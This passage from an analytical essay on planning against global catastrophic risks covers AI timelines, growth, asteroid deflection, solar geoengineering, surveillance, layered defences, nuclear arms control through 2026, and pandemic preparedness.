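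Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted much of this but added a reason to prepare for dangers that might come early, even if they probably won't. If AI arrives soon, only the people already working on its safety can help, whereas many others will have time to join them if it arrives late.

He compared AI that arrived within 20 years with AI that arrived in the following 50. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the next hour of work is worth roughly one divided by the total amount of work that the problem will receive. An extra year of research is therefore worth ten times as much on a problem that will get 100 years of research as on one that will get 1,000. The value of work on early AI, compared with work on later AI, is

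(p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁),

where 1 stands for early AI and 2 for later AI. The probability of each is p, the usefulness of present work given how well people can foresee the problem is n, and the total resources each problem will receive are r. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
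| Usefulness of present work, early to later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total resources, later to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work already done, later to early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

By the median estimates, work on early AI is about three times as valuable, although early AI is also much less likely. The estimates vary so much that their product ranges from about an eighth, using the lowest ones, to about 150, using the highest.

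This model assumes that present work doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that every 1% added to a field today leaves it 1% larger from then on. The comparison then depends on the work already done instead of total resources, and work on later AI comes out about 50% more valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models and tentatively concluded that people should give more attention to early AI. His more general rule is that, other things being equal, people should start earlier and prefer risks that might come early.

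Estimates of when AI will arrive have since changed a great deal. In 2014, Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. By July 2026, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thought transformative AI was likely a decade away, and Lifland and colleagues forecast that it will arrive much sooner. Cotton-Barratt's early period runs until 2035. If AI is at least a third as likely to arrive by then as in the following 50 years, and his colleagues' other median estimates still hold, both of his models favour work on early AI.

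Ord's reasoning now supports more direct work on AI too, because the danger is near enough to understand better and there is less time for recruitment to produce results. It still favours general preparation for risks that are decades away. In *Broad Timelines*, however, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan a portfolio of work for different possible dates.

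### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Differential development requires people to know which technologies to speed up. Speeding up everything would be simpler, and it might also make humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster progress shortens the time civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology and, as in Aschenbrenner's original model, makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

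The first reason is easiest to see with state risks alone. Suppose civilisation has to pass through three stages of technology, each lasting 50 years, with risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year, and is safe afterwards. Its chance of getting through is 78%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 88%. The yearly risk increases sooner, but people face it for half as long.

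Stopping progress would leave civilisation at its present stage, with whatever risk that stage carries, so the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* rejects the assumption that stagnation is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

Transition risks weaken the argument, because going faster doesn't reduce the number of dangerous steps. Suppose the three stages also include one transition with a 10% risk. The chance of survival is then 70% at normal speed and 79% at double speed. But if going faster raises the transition risk above about 21%, normal speed is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk if it contributes to the danger directly or if policy fails badly enough. Their result also applies to all sectors speeding up together, so it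 doesn't justify speeding up AI while safety research and diplomacy continue at their old pace.

Bad policy may be common. Carl Shulman, whom a commenter quotes in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, shares Thorstad's doubt that the world would decide collectively how much to spend on safety. As competing governments grow richer, they might spend the extra money on weapons.

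Another objection, in the comments on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and the coming peak is high. If the present risk were 0.01% a year, staying at that level would be safer for about the first 2,500 years than passing through the three stages, but more dangerous after that. Few people would expect a worldwide halt to last so long. A planner could still use a shorter halt to prepare for the peak, if the preparation reduced the risk enough to justify the wait.

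## Measures that raise another risk, and measures that lower several

Some measures that lower one risk raise another, which is called a risk-risk trade-off. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives the example of nuclear electricity, which reduces greenhouse gas emissions but can help nuclear weapons to spread. The decision to launch a superintelligence is another example. Such trade-offs make it hard to fix the order of steps in a plan, because whether one step is safe may depend on how far others have progressed. Other measures, such as storing food, lower several risks at once, and people could start on them in almost any order.

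### Deflecting asteroids

By 1994, some scientists and weapons laboratories wanted to develop ways of pushing dangerous asteroids off course. The most widely discussed method was to set off a series of nuclear explosions just above the asteroid's surface, each giving a push small enough not to break it apart. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, objected that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. They accepted that hitting the Earth would be harder than missing it, but not orders of magnitude harder.

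A survey of asteroids is the obvious first step in defending the Earth against them, but it would also give an attacker a much wider choice of asteroids to divert towards the Earth. By one calculation, explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put a known asteroid, 1991 OA, on course to hit the Earth in 2070. At the time of that calculation, astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre across whose orbits crossed the Earth's, and only about one a century would pass close enough to be misused in this way. There were probably about 2,000 in all, and once astronomers had found them, a suitable one would pass roughly every five years.

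Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a natural impact that would wreck civilisation at about one in 5,000 per century, or one in 500,000 a year. Even if deflection removed that risk completely, people would be worse off if the chance of somebody using it to cause such an impact was higher. They thought it was probably much higher. They pointed out that Hitler, near the end of the war, had ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive, so fear of retaliation might not stop such a leader.

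Sagan and Ostro recommended waiting until astronomers found an asteroid that was going to hit. The warning would probably come decades ahead, and by then there might be cheaper and safer methods. Comets from far beyond the planets might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought the world couldn't afford a defence against those anyway.

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, published by the charity Founders Pledge, argues that the danger of someone deflecting an asteroid towards the Earth has been overstated. ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body.) An attacker has to hit the Earth, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. The asteroid would also take at least months to arrive, and in that time the political situation might change and defenders could push it away again. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible could make biological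 weapons for much less money.

The comparison with biological weapons is the most convincing of these points, because it applies even to a leader who doesn't care about military usefulness. The point about defenders is a problem for Sagan and Ostro's advice, since a country can push an asteroid away again only if it already has the technology. If one country seems likely to develop deflection anyway, it may be safer for several countries to have it, though Sagan and Ostro called that idea wildly unrealistic.

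In a plan, the decision to build a full asteroid deflection system should probably depend on what astronomers find, not on a date. If a system takes 15 years to build, people can wait for a warning that comes 50 years ahead, but a warning of a few months would leave them with no defence. NASA took part of this step without waiting for a warning when it tested deflection on an asteroid in 2022.

### Solar geoengineering

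Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The most studied method would use high-flying aircraft to spray fine particles into the stratosphere. It could be cheap, with one high estimate at about $50 billion for the equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run it. But the greenhouse gases would remain in the atmosphere, so somebody would have to keep spraying. If the spraying stopped, a "termination shock" could follow, with temperatures rising by about 2°C per decade, roughly ten times the current rate.

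Every country would have a strong reason to keep the spraying going. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra describe a scenario in which it stops anyway, because a pandemic or nuclear war destroys the capacity of every country that could continue it. The catastrophe would have to be enormous. They note that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 flu would have been enough, because countries such as the United States kept their industry.

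The survivors would then face a second catastrophe. They would probably be farming by hand, without fertiliser or fuel, while the climate changed so fast that a different crop suited their region every few years. They would have no climate forecasts to help them choose what to plant. Baum and colleagues couldn't rule out human extinction, though they stress that almost nobody has studied how a society would cope after such a collapse.

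Under their rule, people should use geoengineering if climate change alone is more likely to cause a permanent catastrophe than this double catastrophe is. Suppose that without geoengineering, climate change has a 1% chance of permanently destroying civilisation this century, and that there is a 10% chance of some other disaster large enough to stop the spraying. If the sudden warming made the survivors 5 percentage points more likely never to recover, geoengineering would remove a 1% risk and add a 0.5% risk. If it made them 20 points more likely never to recover, the added risk would be 2%, and people would do better without geoengineering.

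The added risk is proportional to the chance of the other disaster. Halving that chance, from 10% to 5%, would bring the 2% down to 1%, and the two choices would be equally dangerous. Reducing the risk of nuclear war and pandemics therefore makes geoengineering safer, which is a reason to do that work first. There may not be time, however, since one argument for geoengineering is that it could act quickly if an ice sheet were about to collapse.

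In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) think the danger is much smaller than people assume. A termination shock would happen only if geoengineering was producing a lot of cooling, stopped suddenly and stayed off for a long time. They put the threshold for the amount of cooling at a few tenths of a degree. About half of the eventual warming would appear within ten years, so ending 0.4°C of cooling would add only about 0.2°C in the first decade.

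The interruption would also have to last a long time. About 92% of the particles would still be in the stratosphere after a month, and the amount would take more than eight months to fall by half. The land and oceans would then take time to warm. People would therefore have at least a few months to repair the system or switch to spare aircraft. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) cites a later study in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by 20% without a rapid rise in temperature.

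Parker and Irvine conclude that if several powerful countries cooperated and kept backup equipment, a geoengineering system could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes, which are the ones that matter for existential risk. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, call termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if geoengineering stopped, a latent risk because it stays dormant until something else goes badly wrong. Geoengineering would therefore make the unlikely outcomes of climate change much worse, even though it would make the likely ones milder.

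Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would restart the spraying in time. A major solar storm could cause power failures for months or years, and published estimates of the chance of one over roughly a decade range from 0.46% to 20.3%. After a nuclear war or during a severe pandemic, governments would have more urgent things to do. Tang and Kemp point to COVID-19, when countries produced far too few vaccines even though the benefits of making more would have greatly exceeded the cost.

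Both sides could be right about different disasters. A few months is probably enough to recover from a terrorist attack on some airfields, but may not be nearly enough after a nuclear war. The disagreement is then about how likely the largest disasters are while the system is running.

To keep the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade, people would have to take 50 years to phase out each degree of cooling from geoengineering. Tang and Kemp cite a model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. At that rate, the chance of such a war during the 50 years would be about 36%, though it wouldn't necessarily stop the spraying. A planner should therefore know how geoengineering will end before it begins, and shouldn't treat climate change as a finished step once temperatures stop rising.

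### Surveillance against dangerous inventions

Some dangers may give almost no warning. Bostrom (2019) proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that continued technological development will eventually produce something that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world greatly improves its policing and international cooperation. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck.

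In his best-known example, anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. He thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which comes to over 8,000 people worldwide. It would also be impossible to ban the materials.

Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the people willing to attack to change their minds would lower this kind of risk by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to destroy civilisation. If it could take anywhere from one person to several thousand, halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference only in the narrow range of cases where there were just enough of them before.

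He therefore concludes that a general solution needs extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. The world would also need stronger global governance to stop states from using dangerous technologies against one another and to deal with any state that refused to monitor its citizens.

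Bostrom admits that this could be disastrous in another way. A despotic government could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no way to remove it. He claims only that the hypothesis is an overlooked reason in favour of these powers, and doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

The timing is the reverse of that in Sagan and Ostro's argument. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a scientific paper could give people the means of mass destruction within days. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He accepts that even this would make oppression more likely, since a later government could switch it on.

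Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that surveillance might create more of the people it is supposed to stop. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted during China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises many of the people who would like to destroy civilisation, and that their growing number could then seem to justify still more surveillance. This is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for how often it happens. By Bostrom's reasoning, even doubling the number of such people might raise the risk only slightly.

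Ćirković would rather map the technologies that people might develop, identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. Such a map could also help attackers, so someone would have to decide who could read it. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and concedes that in an unlucky world something like total surveillance might be necessary.

Another reply, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions Bostrom's premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology may not keep developing as he assumes. The rarity of such people is less reassuring if one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. The point about technology is stronger, because if governments can stop research in a few especially dangerous areas, they may never need to watch everyone.

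Governments can't avoid both dangers by choosing when to build the system. If they wait for proof that a black ball exists, they may be too late, and if they don't wait, they risk tyranny to guard against something that may never be invented. It is probably most sensible to start with narrower measures, such as screening the staff of high-risk laboratories, and to establish strong limits on political power before extending the surveillance. Bostrom thinks screening could help in the first few years of a new technology, while the technology still requires experts and special equipment.

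### Measures that help with many risks

Resilience involves far fewer trade-offs. Baum and Barrett describe two ways to increase it. One is to keep civilisation working during a catastrophe, for example by building spare capacity into factories and supply chains or protecting the ports and electrical transformers that other systems depend on. The other is to help people survive locally if civilisation fails, with food reserves and ways of producing food in an emergency.

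Food reserves and emergency food production are useful in many situations because several very different catastrophes would cause food shortages. A nuclear war, a large asteroid or a supereruption could each block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. A pandemic could leave crops unharmed but stop people from transporting them. Reserves provide food immediately, and emergency production matters more if harvests fail for several years.

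A planner also needs less precise estimates of each risk when a measure works against several. If a food reserve would help equally after a nuclear war or a supereruption, it doesn't much matter which is more likely. The planner still has to estimate the total risk to compare the reserve with other ways to spend the money.

Refuges are less certain to help than food. Baum and colleagues warn that people who survive in bunkers may not know how to farm afterwards, and that remote rural communities might do better. So it may be worth storing tools, seeds and instructions where people already grow their own food, as well as in bunkers.

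Governments can also adopt all-hazards policies, which address the whole set of risks together, for instance by improving risk assessment, early warning and emergency planning. These policies supplement those for each hazard. The policy researcher Rumtin Sepasspour argues for them in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023). One example is the strategy Congress ordered for supplying American civilians after a catastrophe, because people would need water and shelter whatever had happened.

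| Measure | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Food reserves and emergency food production | Nuclear war, asteroids, supereruptions, collapse of trade | Somebody has to distribute the food |
| Spare industrial capacity | Disasters that interrupt manufacturing, shipping or work | A large enough disaster would destroy the spare capacity too |
| Refuges | Pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids | They protect few people, who then have to rebuild |
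| General government readiness | Disasters that leave a government able to act | It needs a competent government at the time |

None of these measures would help much against a hostile superintelligence determined to kill the survivors. Baum and Barrett give another exception, a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth and everything near it. They think only a small portion of global catastrophic risks would cause immediate extinction like this. Resilience also does little about a permanent tyranny, because the population may be alive and well fed, and the emergency powers and food reserves might even be useful to a dictator.

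Resilience may also have trade-offs, since leaders who expected their country to survive a nuclear war might be slightly more willing to risk one. This effect is probably small for food reserves, because a nuclear war would still kill an enormous number of people, but the effect would be a good reason to share the reserves and the knowledge with other countries.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Against an engineered virus, laboratory security would be prevention, quarantines and vaccines would be response, and isolated communities with their own food would provide resilience.

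Humanity goes extinct only if all three layers fail. Suppose that prevention fails against 10% of threats, response fails against 20% of the catastrophes that start, and resilience fails in 50% of those that become global. Out of 1,000 threats, 100 would start, 20 would become global and 10 would cause extinction. The chance that any one threat causes extinction is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

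Halving any one of the three failure rates halves the combined failure rate, from 1% to 0.5%. Cutting resilience's failure rate from 50% to 25% helps as much as cutting prevention's from 10% to 5%. A planner should look for the layer where halving the failure rate takes the fewest resources, often a neglected one. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that it is usually best to invest substantially in all three.

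Better resilience makes extinction less likely, but in this example 2% of threats still become global catastrophes. Someone who also wants to save the people alive today therefore has an extra reason to favour prevention and response.

The calculation changes if the layers tend to fail together. Suppose 5% of threats would defeat all three layers, perhaps because those threats involve an intelligent opponent, and the layers fail independently against the rest. If each layer's average failure rate across all threats is still 10%, 20% and 50% respectively, the chance of extinction is more than five times as high.

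| | Failures independent | 5% of threats defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1% | 5.4% |
| Halve one layer's failure rate against ordinary threats | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Halve the number of threats that defeat every layer | Does not apply | 2.9% |

Improving a layer against ordinary threats now achieves very little. Finding out what the worst threats have in common and dealing with that would be much better. If the layers' failures coincided as far as possible, 10% of threats would cause extinction, and small improvements to response or resilience would make no difference.

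Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. A major war could distract the governments that were preventing pandemics, divide the countries that would need to cooperate on a vaccine, and use up food reserves. Geoengineering could also make layers fail together, since a disaster that stopped the spraying would also have weakened the survivors. The layers will be more independent if different organisations run them with separate supplies, and if some can work without electricity or international trade.

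### How much shared measures could achieve

Shared measures can work in the first two layers as well. Baum and Barrett mention Wilson's proposal for a single international treaty on dangerous emerging technologies, which would set common rules for laboratory safety and oversight of scientific publications. Better relations between countries would reduce the risk of both nuclear and biological war. In its analysis of asteroids, Founders Pledge also favours general arms control over trying to guess which future weapon will matter most.

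Preventive measures become harder to apply across several risks as they become more effective. A treaty can require every laboratory to be careful, but inspectors need different skills to check a virus, a uranium plant and an AI system. Proposals that would cover nearly every risk, such as a world government with total surveillance or a benevolent superintelligence, could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. Food reserves are much safer, but they come into use only after prevention and response have failed.

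Ord's estimates give a rough limit on how much shared resilience measures could reduce total risk. If these measures halved every risk except AI, his total for this century would fall from about 17% to about 13%. Even if they removed every other risk, which is unrealistic, the 10% from AI would remain. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous would expect shared measures to account for more of the total reduction.

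Shared measures could therefore make up much of the early part of a unified plan. Governments could start on food reserves, spare capacity and emergency planning immediately, without agreeing on which risk is greatest or waiting for one another. These measures wouldn't be enough to reach existential security, which also requires preventing the catastrophes that nobody would survive. Most of that prevention work is specific to each technology.

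## Step-by-step plans for nuclear weapons, asteroids, pandemics and climate

Planning for a single risk ought to be much easier than planning for all of them, because the planner doesn't have to weigh one risk against another, such as asteroids against AI. If step-by-step plans work at all, they should work for a single risk. Governments and researchers have tried them for nuclear weapons, asteroids, pandemics and climate change.

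### Nuclear weapons: 13 steps, then 64 actions

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 member countries. Five of them (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have nuclear weapons and must pursue disarmament. The others promise never to acquire any. The members meet about every five years to review progress. In 2000 they agreed on 13 "practical steps" towards disarmament, listed in the Arms Control Association's *2000 NPT Review Conference Final Document*.

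The five nuclear powers undertook to eliminate their arsenals completely, so the end state was clear, but the steps towards it were less so. In the only step with a deadline in years, countries would try to negotiate, within five years, a treaty to stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons. The steps also weren't numbered in the order they would have to happen. The promise to eliminate all the weapons was step 6, while developing ways to verify disarmament, which would have to come earlier, was step 13.

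Step 7 did contain a real sequence, but it failed. The United States and Russia were to bring START II, a treaty cutting their long-range weapons, into force and then conclude START III, while preserving the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But the Russian parliament had made START II conditional on the US Senate approving changes to the missile defence treaty, and the Senate never did. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States effectively shelved START II when it withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002. Negotiations on START III were supposed to begin only after START II entered into force, so the condition for starting them was never met.

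The two countries instead signed a short treaty in 2002 and a fuller one, New START, in 2010. Their arsenals kept shrinking even though step 7 had collapsed. The test ban treaty also stalled. In 2000 it lacked 16 of the 44 ratifications it needed, and it was still not in force in 2026. Yet the voluntary halt to testing, which the members intended as a stopgap, has largely held. North Korea is the only country to have openly tested a nuclear weapon this century, though the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020.

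The 13 steps are hard to grade as a whole. Squassoni (2009) assessed them for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, in *Grading Progress on 13 Steps Toward Nuclear Disarmament* and found that some were too vague to measure. Most also required all the nuclear powers to act, and while some countries did, others used the inaction of the rest as an excuse. Mitsuru Kurosawa, a Japanese disarmament specialist, had called the measures "very ambiguous" soon after they were adopted, in *Practical Steps for Nuclear Disarmament* (2001).

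NPT members responded to slow progress with a longer list. The Review Conference's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions* (2010) built on the earlier steps and contained 64 actions. *The NPT Action Plan Monitoring Report* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015) assessed how far countries had carried them out by February 2015.

| Subject | Actions | Under way | Limited progress | No progress |
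|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament | 22 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

Gandenberger and her co-authors work for a group that campaigns for disarmament, so they may have marked the nuclear powers harshly. But the difference between the rows is large, and they convincingly explain part of it. For most of the actions on the spread of weapons, countries had to continue what they were already doing, while disarmament required the nuclear powers to change. Even the top mark meant only that countries were making progress. The monitors had nothing definite to check when countries promised to "encourage" or "facilitate" something, and the plan had no benchmarks or official monitoring.

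NPT members did make one promise in 2010 that anybody could check, which was to hold a conference in 2012 on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The conference didn't take place, and Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest in 2013. A dispute over a new proposal for the conference then prevented agreement at the 2015 review. Setting a date made the failure obvious but didn't give anyone a stronger reason to act.

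### Steps or a ban

By 2015 the nuclear powers and some of their allies were calling the 64 actions a long-term roadmap and wanted to extend them for at least another five years. Many other countries had lost patience. In 2012, 16 countries signed a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, and by 2014 a similar statement had 155 signatures. This movement led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons and came into force in 2021.

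Supporters of the step-by-step approach think countries will give up nuclear weapons only as they come to feel safer without them, so better relations, smaller arsenals and reliable inspections have to come first. Supporters of a ban reply that a sequence lets any nuclear power block all the later steps by refusing to complete an early one. They hope that declaring the weapons illegal will make them less acceptable, and that this will eventually change what governments do.

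The history of START II is good evidence for the complaint about blocking. However, no country with nuclear weapons has joined the ban, so the ban has not yet eliminated any warheads. It does provide a much better test of completion, because a nuclear power that joined would normally have to destroy its weapons within ten years. The underlying disagreement is about what would persuade a nuclear power to join, and neither side can point to a major one that has given up its arsenal.

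### Nuclear arms control in 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving their strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century (Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, *The NPT After New York*). Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). At the NPT review conference that spring, Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider the offer.

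Part of the problem is a dispute about order. The United States wants talks that include China, but China has no interest in joining and says that the countries with the largest arsenals have the main responsibility. Figures in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) support both sides. China has about 620 warheads, and even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of either the US or the Russian stockpile. But China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, so American planners have some reason not to wait.

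The NPT review conference ended in May without an agreement, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. Because the conference works by consensus, this dispute prevented any agreement on the rest. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a smaller agreement on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

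An agreement would not have achieved much anyway, because the five nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened, including a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for weapons. In 2000, the members had hoped to conclude a treaty on that material within five years. The next review conference is in 2031.

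In November 2026, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. That total has fallen almost every year since the end of the Cold War, because the United States and Russia have dismantled retired warheads faster than countries have deployed new ones. SIPRI expects the trend to reverse. The number of warheads available for use has already started to rise. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it at about 9,745, roughly 130 more than the estimate for a year earlier.

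### Smaller goals for reducing nuclear risk

A planner could give up on a route to zero and look for smaller goals that are each worth achieving on their own. Rethink Priorities did this in its unfinished list, which covers only ways to make nuclear conflict or an accidental detonation less likely. The researchers rated each goal by its effect and difficulty. The table gives a selection.

| Goal | Reduction in nuclear risk | Difficulty |
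|---|---|---|
| Complete nuclear disarmament | Major | Almost impossible unless the world changes radically |
| Fewer missiles in silos | Major | Very hard |
| Fewer warheads on each missile | Major | Moderately hard |
| Fewer nuclear accidents | Major | Moderately hard |
| Better early warning systems | Moderate | Somewhat hard |
| Hotlines between all nuclear powers | Moderate | Moderately hard |
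| Promises to use nuclear weapons in fewer situations | Small | Not very hard |

Based on these ratings, a planner would prioritize preventing accidents and reducing the number of warheads on each missile over complete disarmament. The researchers call the ratings tentative, and they did most of the work before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Reducing the number of warheads on each missile has become harder since then. Now that New START has ended, SIPRI expects Russia to put more warheads on each missile, and the United States may do the same with its existing launchers.

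The list still has no order and no tests for when a goal has been met. One entry, "increasing or decreasing the accuracy of nuclear weapons", leaves even the direction open, because making a nuclear war less destructive could also make one more likely. The researchers often didn't know whether progress towards a goal would lower or raise the risk, and without knowing that, a planner can't decide which goal should come first.

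They also think preventing nuclear conflict is the least promising of their four categories for extra resources. They would rather see those resources go to limiting the damage from a war, helping society recover, or strengthening the field in general. A charity could make progress on emergency food, for example, without persuading any government to give up weapons.

### Asteroids

Astronomers have had much more success following a sequence of steps against asteroids. In 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. Astronomers reached it two or three years late. In 2005, Congress gave NASA the harder target of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. By 2025, astronomers had still found somewhat less than half of an estimated 25,000.

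The first target mattered far more for existential risk because only the larger asteroids could threaten civilisation. Astronomers have found nearly all of those and know that none is likely to hit the Earth in the next century. The survey has shown that most of the danger people once had to allow for doesn't exist, though it hasn't changed any asteroid's path. The survey is much less useful for comets.

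The second target was delayed mainly because of equipment and money. Ground-based telescopes have trouble seeing small, dark asteroids and can't look close to the Sun. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, that will detect asteroids by their heat, and plans to launch it by 2028. The mission's designers expect to find about two-thirds of the target asteroids still undiscovered within five years and to meet the 90% target in roughly a decade, nearly twenty years after the deadline.

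The next step was to test whether anyone could deflect an asteroid. In September 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres across that orbited a larger asteroid every 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA chose this target because telescopes on Earth could measure any change in its orbit. The team had decided in advance that a change of at least 73 seconds would count as success. The impact shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes.

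Rock thrown off by the collision pushed Dimorphos in the same direction as the spacecraft had, just as escaping gas pushes a rocket forward. The total push was probably two to five times what the spacecraft alone would have given. The European Space Agency launched the Hera spacecraft in 2024 to measure the asteroid's mass and inspect the damage, because engineers need both kinds of data to predict how a different asteroid would respond.

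The survey has to come first because deflecting an asteroid by impact works only with years of warning. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. A push of that size along the path of an asteroid orbiting the Sun would shift its position by roughly 250 kilometres a year, so moving it by the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, would take 25 years. A heavier spacecraft or several spacecraft could shorten this.

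The White House published an action plan for planetary defence in 2023. Its six goals cover detection, modelling, deflection technology, international cooperation, emergency procedures and management within the government. Each action has a responsible agency and a timeframe. Although this is one country's plan, a better American asteroid survey protects everybody, which makes cooperation unusually easy. The main exception is deflection technology, which could be misused.

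The plan for asteroids also includes thresholds, set in advance, for responding to a possible impact. An international network of observatories issues a warning when an asteroid more than ten metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. Space agencies start considering possible missions if the asteroid is more than about 50 metres across and could hit within 50 years. In early 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. The network issued its warning, the agencies began discussing their options, and further observations then reduced the estimated chance to almost nothing.

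### Pandemics

In 2022, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt published *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a plan for pandemics written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. It mainly addresses deliberate attacks. Esvelt warned that within a decade, tens of thousands of people could have the skill and information to cause a new pandemic by themselves. An attacker might also release several viruses at once in different airports, so that doctors and vaccine makers would face them all together.

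Each of the plan's three parts contains several measures:

- To delay attacks, companies that make DNA to order would check every order for dangerous sequences. Countries would agree not to look for new viruses capable of causing pandemics, and laboratories would be liable for the harm from a catastrophe.
- To detect an attack, laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in samples from sewage and travellers, and look for anything that was growing exponentially. This could reveal a virus that nobody had thought to test for.
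- To defend people, governments would give essential workers very reliable respirators, so that food, water, electricity and policing could continue. Buildings would also use lamps that kill germs in the air with far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that appears to be safe for people.

Work on these steps has to proceed in parallel, although in an outbreak they would happen in sequence, since people have to detect a virus before they know to put on their respirators. Delay only postpones the moment when somebody succeeds, so it is never finished, and work on detection can't wait for it. Respirators and lamps take years to make and install, so a government that waited for a warning before ordering them would be too late.

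The parts also make one another more useful. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak ten days earlier means about a tenth as many people are infected when the response begins. Without respirators or another way to stop transmission, most of that advantage soon disappears. Good enough respirators will also work against a virus that screening DNA orders failed to stop.

Countries' progress so far is very uneven. Many DNA companies screen their orders, but most countries don't legally require it. Esvelt and colleagues tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The US government introduced rules in 2024 that tied federal research money to screening, then ordered a rewrite in May 2025, around when they were due to take effect.

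Attackers can also change what they order. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers and the software companies wrote a patch that let the software catch about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The patch was a success, but it doesn't complete a step the way finding the large asteroids did, because someone may later find another gap.

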